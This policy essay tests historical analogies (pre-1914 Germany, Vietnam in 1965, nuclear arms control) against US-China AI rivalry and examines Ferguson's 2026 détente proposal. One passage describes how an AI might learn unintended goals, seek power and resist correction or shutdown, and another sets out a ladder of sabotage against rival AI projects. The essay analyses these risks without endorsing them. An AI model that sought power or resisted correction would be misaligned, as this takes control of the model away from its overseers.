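None of these studies tests the claim about temporary leads. Dale Copeland, whose theory of trade and war fits Japan in 1941, argued earlier in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state that starts a major war usually has strong armed forces but expects a deep and lasting decline, and so prefers to fight soon. When there are several great powers, only one that is clearly stronger than each of the others can take that risk, but when there are only two, either might take it.

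Germany in 1914 is his most important case. It had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice as many people and its industry was growing fast. There was also an arms race on land, a kind that Strachan observes attracts less attention than naval races because no single weapon symbolizes it. In 1913 Germany enlarged its army and France lengthened its military service. Russia then adopted a programme to make its peacetime army about 40 percent larger by 1917, and was building railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner.

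In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the emperor that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months because the navy was not ready. In the spring of 1914 Moltke urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a war before Russia finished rearming. Jagow later wrote that he had refused.

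Copeland goes further than most historians in arguing that German leaders wanted a major war in July 1914 and manoeuvred to get one. Many others believe that German leaders hoped for a local war between Austria and Serbia and accepted the danger of a larger one. On either view, the expectation that Germany would be weaker by 1917 made the risk easier to take. The arms race on land had helped create that expectation, so it contributed to the war more directly than Strachan's naval example suggests.

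In 1905, defeat by Japan and revolution at home had weakened Russia, France's ally, so Germany was in a stronger position than it would be again before the First World War. It picked a quarrel with France over Morocco but did not attack. In 1914 it had a smaller advantage, expected to lose it, and risked war. Strachan's point that states do not attack just because they are ahead fits 1905 well, while Copeland's theory fits 1914.

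Even so, most declining states do not start major wars. Britain let the United States overtake it, and the Soviet Union fell further behind in the 1980s without attacking a stronger state. Copeland's book, like his later one on trade, concentrates on wars and crises, so it cannot show how often fear of decline leads to war.

### The 1914 comparison in 2026

Yale historian Odd Arne Westad compares the present with the years before 1914 in his 2026 book *The Coming Storm*. He thinks that period is a better guide than the Cold War, according to the Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026). In Feinberg, Westad and Patja's *Arne Westad on ‘The Coming Storm’* (2026), a podcast interview, he likens China to Germany and the United States to Britain. Britain promoted free trade but began to turn away from it as other countries caught up, and he believes the United States has done the same this century.

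Westad also describes how Germans came to believe that Britain would always hold them back, and he senses a similar belief about the United States spreading in China. Because average family income in China is a sixth or a seventh of the American figure, people there expect much more growth. In another interview, *The Coming Storm*, he says that a great-power war is "more likely than not" in the foreseeable future if current trends continue.

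Westad's March essay in *Foreign Affairs*, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (2026), opens with the British foreign secretary Edward Grey's recollection that the international sky had seemed clearer in early 1914. Westad takes this as a sign that leaders can feel safe a few months before a catastrophe, while Strachan cites a similar remark by Churchill as evidence that the naval race had stopped being dangerous. Both readings are fair, because by then the danger lay in the Balkans and on Germany's border with Russia rather than in the North Sea.

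In *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations concludes from a conversation with Westad that the present resembles the years before 1914, that leaders can stumble into a war none of them chose, and that they can avoid past mistakes if they understand them. Some people in 1914 thought that if war was coming, it should come sooner rather than later, an idea Westad finds terrifying. The lesson Westad puts first is to end small conflicts before they spread.

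Westad tells a story about the German emperor, Wilhelm II, that shows why. When officials called Wilhelm back from a sailing holiday in July 1914 because of trouble in the Balkans, he complained that he had seen thirteen such crises and that the powers had contained them all. Suppose each crisis has a 5 percent chance of becoming a general war. Anyone who always predicts peace will then be right about nearly every crisis, but the chance of at least one general war in fourteen crises is slightly more than half.

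Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think AI will make smaller wars more likely to draw in great powers. No Cold War proxy war led to a direct war between the superpowers, but they attribute this partly to leaders having hours to decide and some ability to restrain their clients. Faster, more autonomous weapons could leave leaders less time to decide and to restrain clients. They judge only the direction of this change, not its size, so their argument supports Westad's advice about small wars more than it supports his odds.

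Westad's comparison of China to Germany is less convincing. Germany's leaders risked war in 1914 mainly because they expected Russia to outgrow them, and Russia has no obvious counterpart in the comparison. China's leaders have been turning away American chips, which suggests they think they can wait. The United States, which has the strongest armed forces and worries about China's growth, fits Copeland's description at least as well. AI could reverse these positions if an American laboratory came close to superintelligence and China expected to fall behind permanently.

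Samet, in a review on Kritik Bakis, notices that Westad writes both that many people now think a great-power war is only a matter of time and that people consider it highly unlikely, as they did before 1914. If both moods count as signs of danger, no survey of opinion could reassure Westad. Westad also sees almost no evidence that nuclear weapons make war impossible. That is true, but they make it harder to believe in the quick victory that generals were planning for in 1914.

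Westad mostly recommends buying time. On Taiwan, he suggests that the United States declare that it would not support independence under any circumstances, and that China say it would use force only if the island formally declared independence. His interviewer, Michael Feinberg, objected that this only postpones the problem. Westad replied that nineteenth-century diplomacy had also postponed a general war for almost a hundred years, giving other things time to change. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?* adds that international institutions and America's alliances offer advantages that did not exist in 1914, if leaders use them well.

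### A race that nobody can count

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that a country could lose a real race, that the race could lead to war, and that people could lose control of the AI.

The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty about who is ahead. Before 1914 the British overestimated the German fleet, even though anybody could see a battleship on the slipway. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they could count ships, and Rendall and colleagues consider the existing tests of models imprecise and often misleading. Laboratories also keep some of their best models private.

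Two states that disagree about who is stronger may be unable to strike a bargain. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 20, so states with even chances would rather split the prize. But if each believes that its AI gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Secret cyberattacks could make these overestimates worse, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already got into its systems.

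AI could also create the fear of decline that Copeland describes. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become decisive before the other side could catch up. Some analysts worry that such an AI could find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligence. Others think spies would soon eliminate any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that states that feared a first strike, even without good reason, could still be dangerously quick to act in a crisis.

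They do not claim that preventive war is likely, and give two main reasons for doubt. First, superintelligence does not exist yet, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Second, a state might be unable to stop a rival's programme, because cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless.

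The point about science fiction is weaker now that American export rules mention superintelligence. The nuclear objection is much harder to answer. Rendall and colleagues respond to it by citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. But the United States had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy could demand that the Soviet Union remove them. A government that suspected a rival's AI of improving itself would have no such clear evidence and no simple demand to make. Rendall and colleagues therefore think an attack would be most likely if the acceleration were obvious. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, which seems a more plausible route to war than an unprovoked attack on data centres.

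The risk of losing control has no close equivalent in the naval race, because a dreadnought could not pursue aims of its own. An AI might learn goals that its developers did not intend and resist correction, since gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help it achieve almost any goal. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would exist by 2043. Experts disagree about whether developers would notice the problem in time.

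Racing makes this risk worse because careful work takes longer. It also encourages secrecy and makes cooperation between the two countries harder. Even if most developers are careful, the least cautious one can decide the outcome. If five laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will go ahead.

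Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety, whereas one in a close race could not. This is a serious argument, because a developer with a rival only weeks behind has a strong reason to skip tests. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument assumes China would not attack to prevent the lead and that Washington would use the lead for safety. They think the current administration has shown little interest in doing so.

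The possibility of losing control gives a state a second reason to fear a rival's project, because the state might suffer whether the project succeeded or failed. But it also creates a common interest that Britain and Germany lacked. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain if the other lost control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend similar sharing on AI safety, which a country could begin without waiting for a treaty.

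### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that states may act to stop a rival's AI project and try to base a stable peace on that threat. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every great power expects others to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, none has much reason to try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

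They describe a ladder of possible responses. A state would begin by spying on a rival's developers, then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. It could then openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. Burying the data centres would not solve the problem, since it could take three to five times as long as building them above ground, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave them vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

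Such a standoff would be stable only if each side knew what the other regarded as intolerable and how it might respond. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend placing large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers. AI might carry out some inspections and, without revealing company secrets, report whether a site was training a forbidden model.

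The most serious objection is that a state may have no attack that is both strong enough to work and safe enough to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months. Israel and the United States, which are widely believed to have made the worm, bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

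They could do so partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it. An American attack on Chinese data centres now would be far riskier, and so would a Chinese attack on American ones. If cyberattacks delayed a rival's project by only a few months, the threatened state would have to choose between accepting the rival's lead and bombing a nuclear power. The rival might well bet that the threatened state would accept its lead.

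## How to test a historical analogy before relying on it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their case for deterrence by sabotage on an analogy with nuclear deterrence. People who argue by analogy take the known similarities between two situations as evidence that the situations are also alike in some way nobody has observed yet.

An analogy gives a busy official a description of the problem, a forecast and a plan at once, which makes it easy to overlook how much of them came from the past case. The same case can also support opposite advice. Gural notes in *Is This Another Munich?* that during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers invoked Pearl Harbor both to warn of a Soviet surprise attack and to argue against an American first strike.

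Gural goes too far in concluding that analogies are of little use for prediction and dangerous in the hands of leaders. The same essay uses Britain's decline after the First World War to warn Washington against overextending itself. People will keep reasoning from the past, so it helps to know how to do it with fewer mistakes.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines whether analogies shaped President Lyndon Johnson's decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then to send a large army to the South, or only helped justify those decisions to the public. Khong read declassified records of private meetings and interviewed officials who had taken part.

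Khong identifies six things an analogy helps an official do: define the situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and assess each option's chances of success, morality and dangers. American officials used the Korean War in all six ways when they were deciding what to do in Vietnam in 1965. Those who had Korea in mind saw a communist north attacking a non-communist south, thought American credibility was at stake, and concluded that they should send troops. They expected success because South Korea had survived, and they thought it right to resist aggression. They also saw a danger that China would intervene, as it had in Korea in late 1950 when American troops approached its border.

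Khong's best test of the Korean analogy draws on officials' memory of China's intervention in the Korean War. In the winter of 1964–65, Johnson's officials considered carrying on as before, bombing North Vietnam hard and fast, or bombing it gradually, and Johnson chose the last. In July the options included withdrawing, holding on with the troops already there, sending more, and using heavy bombers to force the North to give in, and Johnson sent more troops. A general wish to contain communism explains why he fought, but it fits the harsher options equally well. The Korean analogy also explains why he held back, because officials who relied on it wanted to save the South without bringing in China.

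This is good evidence, though not proof, that the analogy mattered. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, so a president who had never heard of Korea might still have been careful. Johnson also had bills on health care and voting rights before Congress that summer and did not want a debate about war. Khong's evidence is stronger against the claim that officials use analogies only to persuade the public, since they kept using them in private.

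Other analogies supported different conclusions. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared hesitation over Vietnam with Munich, which made the stakes look enormous. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought the Americans were repeating the experience of France, whose war in Vietnam had ended in 1954 with the loss of its base at Dien Bien Phu.

In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memorandum listing the ways South Vietnam differed from Korea. The United Nations had authorised the defence of South Korea, and dozens of countries had supported it. South Korea had a stable government and a population ready to fight. The Korean War began when about 100,000 soldiers invaded across a recognised border, whereas the war in Vietnam grew out of an insurgency and slow infiltration.

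The list changed few minds. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memorandum on whether the French comparison was useful, and found many differences. France had fought a colonial war that was unpopular at home, and its governments kept falling. Most of what Bundy wrote about France was accurate, but officials examined the unwelcome analogy much more critically than the one that supported their policy.

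Khong explains this psychologically. People tend to pick a past event that looks like the present one on the surface, use it to fill in what they do not know, and then discount information that does not fit. Their own careers influence which event comes to mind. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state in 1965, had run Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government. Ball's analogy turned out to be the better guide, but he could have been right by luck, because he too was drawing on the war he knew best.

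### Sorting facts before choosing a case

Ernest May, whose 1973 book criticised the use of the Munich analogy in decisions about Vietnam, later wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) with Richard Neustadt, a Harvard political scientist who had advised presidents. They recommend a procedure that fits on a sheet of paper. An official first sorts statements about the present into known, unclear and presumed. The official then lists how each past case that has come up resembles the present and how it differs.

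The order matters because an official who starts with the past case tends to fill gaps in the present with details from it. The swine flu scare of 1976 is one of their main examples. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died from a virus that resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Officials knew the virus had infected other soldiers on the base, but it was unclear whether it could spread outside. They presumed that it might be as deadly as in 1918, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, no pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after reports that some recipients had become paralysed.

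Neustadt and May draw another test from this case. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on an advisory committee, asked what new information would make his colleagues reconsider vaccinating everybody. They had no clear answer. If people can't name any evidence that would change their minds, they are probably treating a presumption as a fact.

Listing the differences between two cases does not show how much each one matters. A single difference can ruin an argument that twenty others leave intact. The useful differences are those that break the chain of causes that produced the earlier result. For example, when comparing chip controls with the oil embargo of 1941, the fact that China has turned away chips it is allowed to buy matters far more than the difference in size between chips and barrels of oil.

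Paine's rule for testing an argument is to state it, give the strongest counterargument, and then rebut that counterargument. The counterargument has to be one that a well-informed opponent would make, because a weak one is easy to rebut. If the rebuttal succeeds only in part, the writer should claim less. Her own reply about the tsar's incompetence succeeded only in part, because it left Japan's leaders with less of the credit for the 1905 victory.

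### The crises that nobody remembers

A careful comparison can still mislead if the case became famous for being unusual. People remember surprise attacks and collapsing empires but mostly forget warnings that worked and leaders who decided not to fight.

Even a complete list of known successful warnings would probably be too short, because when a government acts on a warning and no attack follows, the warning may look like a false alarm. In June 1961 Iraq's ruler, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed newly independent Kuwait as part of his country. Britain landed troops there on 1 July, and Iraq did not invade. The warning may have prevented an invasion, or Qasim may never have planned one. In August 1990 Iraq did invade Kuwait, after many officials abroad had taken its preparations for a bluff, and the invasion became a standard example of surprise.

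If books cover attacks more often than cases without one, they can make attacks seem far more common than they were. Suppose that states have believed 200 times in history that their position was about to get worse, and that they attacked in 10 of those cases. If books discuss 9 of the 10 attacks but only 5 of the 190 cases without an attack, a reader will find that such states attacked in 9 of 14 cases, or 64 percent, when the true figure is 5 percent. Reading more books with the same bias will not correct the error.

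Famous cases can still show that something is possible. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, for example, shows that a government may start a war that many of its own leaders expect to lose. A well-documented case can also show how one step led to the next, which helps an analyst know what to look for.

### Forty-three works on AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most common source of analogies for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, when scientists argued about secrecy and international control. Others cover treaties and international bodies, strategy between rival states, or domestic safety rules.

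Hatz finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful for three purposes, none of which requires the two to be very similar. First, nuclear theory supplies a vocabulary for deterrence and stability. Second, the history offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Third, the history can make similarly bold proposals for AI respectable, because serious people once considered giving up national control of the world's most powerful weapon.

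Copying nuclear institutions directly is the weakest use of the nuclear analogy. Many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most stress the limits of the idea. AI is largely software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies. Governments also lack the kind of shared view of its dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. The works on domestic safety rules are more optimistic, because nuclear power stations and airlines already have tested methods for reporting accidents and proving that a system is safe enough to run.

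The review is useful for seeing how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but it cannot yet show whether their lessons are correct, and its favourable verdict deserves some caution. It included only works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so it probably left out authors who thought the comparison worthless. Hatz also counts it as a benefit when a difference shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair in a single case, but if similarities and differences both count in the analogy's favour, it is hard to see what could count against it.

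It also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear weapons were invented only once. Nobody can rerun that history to find out which events mattered.

### Ferguson's argument for détente

Ferguson's paper of June 2026 is a good test case because he states his analogies openly and bases a policy on them. His main analogy is to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and came close to war over Cuba. Arms control talks in the 1970s and 1980s made the race more stable. He thinks the United States and China are heading for a similar crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories, and that they should go straight to détente, a deliberate easing of tension, based on limits on AI.

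Ferguson was writing soon after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. He thinks China has reason to fear an American cyberattack while it has nothing comparable. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop other states and groups from getting models of that level, much as the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty tried to limit the number of nuclear powers. American companies would agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

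Neustadt and May's first step gives roughly this result:

| Claim that the argument needs | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The superpowers came close to war in 1962 and limited their missiles in 1972 | Known |
| The best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones | Known |
| Models like Mythos can do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons | Unclear |
| Washington can make American companies keep an agreement | Unclear |
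| The fear of 1962 led to the limits of 1972 | Presumed |
| Chinese leaders fear an American first strike by cyberattack | Presumed |
| China will accept limits because it is behind | Presumed |

The fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 led to some agreements, but also to a Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles during the crisis and around 1,500 by 1972, more than the United States. If China followed that example, a crisis over Taiwan would lead to ten years of hurried catching up before it led to limits.

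As evidence of Chinese fears, Ferguson cites an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which calls for research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets. The fear is plausible, but the article is weak evidence that Chinese leaders expect an attack, because a security minister would be likely to write this in any year.

### Does the weaker side negotiate?

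Ferguson's argument depends on China being willing to negotiate while it is behind, but he admits that the Soviet Union, his own historical example, would not discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up. He answers that China is more exposed than the Soviet Union was, because American leaders now show less restraint than President Truman did when only the United States had the bomb.

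The strongest counterargument is that weaker powers have refused nuclear limits more than once. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan before it had a bomb. China is doing much the same today. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that this gap gives China less reason to accept a ceiling.

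Ferguson could reply with the naval treaty of 1922, a case he does not use. Japan agreed to have only three battleships for every five American and five British ones. It had wanted a better ratio, but the United States could easily have outbuilt it. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer at home. The treaty held for more than ten years. A weaker state may therefore sign a treaty like this if it would lose an open race, gets something it values and can count what the other side has.

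The Soviet Union also signed narrower agreements while it was behind. In June 1963 it agreed to a direct communications link with Washington, because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. In August it signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Neither agreement froze the Soviet arsenal below the American one, and other countries could detect most forbidden tests from far away. These agreements are a better precedent than the 1972 limits for what Beijing might accept now.

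### Checking, ownership and speed

The missile limits of 1972 worked because each side could count the other's launchers with satellites like those that had ended the missile gap scare, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what is being trained there. Baker, in a work Hatz reviews, argues that states could make this problem manageable by tracking chips. Another work in the review points out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and that anyone can copy a trained model once its weights are public. Moonshot has already published the weights of its strongest model, so a promise to train no more such models would not take that one out of circulation.

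Ownership is a second difference, because the governments of 1972 owned the missiles they were limiting. Ferguson addresses this with another analogy, comparing the leading American AI companies to the five Mafia families of New York in the 1950s. He says a regulator could no more restrain the companies than the FBI could restrain the Mafia then. But the companies are legal businesses that operate openly, and the government already controls what American chipmakers may sell abroad. Unlike the Mafia bosses, some prominent people in technology have also asked for stricter rules. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of such calls in September, from them and from prominent people in politics.

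Ferguson's own account of how the Mafia wars ended also fits his proposal badly. The families had tried to settle their disputes through the Commission, but that agreement among rivals failed, and prosecutors succeeded by breaking up the Commission in trials in the mid-1980s. This suggests that Washington should set rules for the AI companies rather than rely on a pact among them. When Ferguson wrote, President Trump had just signed an order asking some developers to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release, but compliance was voluntary.

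The difference in speed weakens the analogy most. The superpowers signed their first missile limits nine and a half years after the Cuban crisis, and the negotiations alone took 30 months. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and Ferguson thought OpenAI might already have done so. Even if it took others 18 months, 30 months of negotiations would end a year after they had matched the model the negotiators were trying to contain. Negotiators could set a limit that rises as models improve, but they would then have to agree on how to measure improvement, which is harder than counting launchers.

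### What happened after June

Washington and Beijing had begun moving toward talks on AI before Ferguson published. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious incidents. He left chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

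After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but noted that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

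The U.S.-China channel for AI alerts looks like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it is much less defined. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A government warned about a runaway model would need to know whether to disconnect something, call its own laboratories or wait.

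Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and major military actions, which are very different commitments. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. At the same summit, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

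Even nuclear arms control, the model for Ferguson's détente, was in poor condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads had expired in February. In Shenzhen the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

These events support Ferguson less than they may seem to. He expected fear to lead China to negotiate, but China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Leaders who mainly wanted to protect a tariff truce would have done much the same.

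### How much of the argument survives

The case for talking to China still holds, and it depends on the analogy less than any other part of the argument. Both countries would suffer if one of them lost control of a dangerous model or mistook an accident for an attack. The agreements of 1963 show that rivals can reduce that danger even when one is well behind and both keep competing. Bessent took a similar view in November when he said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

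The claim that China will accept limits because it is behind has little support. Japan accepted limits in 1922 partly because the Americans and British gave up something Japan cared about. The obvious equivalent for China is looser controls on the best chips and the machines that make them, but the United States has kept chips out of the talks and tightened its rules during them. China has also behaved as if it can wait.

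The proposal to keep Mythos-level models from spreading is the weakest part. Within months, the two governments would have to define a standard that keeps changing, check software they cannot see and restrain companies that publish their models. A narrower agreement to track large concentrations of chips has a better chance, because inspectors could count the chips.

Alexander's test applies here too. Ferguson's argument would deserve more confidence if Washington offered to discuss chip controls, if Beijing confirmed in its own words the promise on military decisions, or if the two governments named the people who will answer the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
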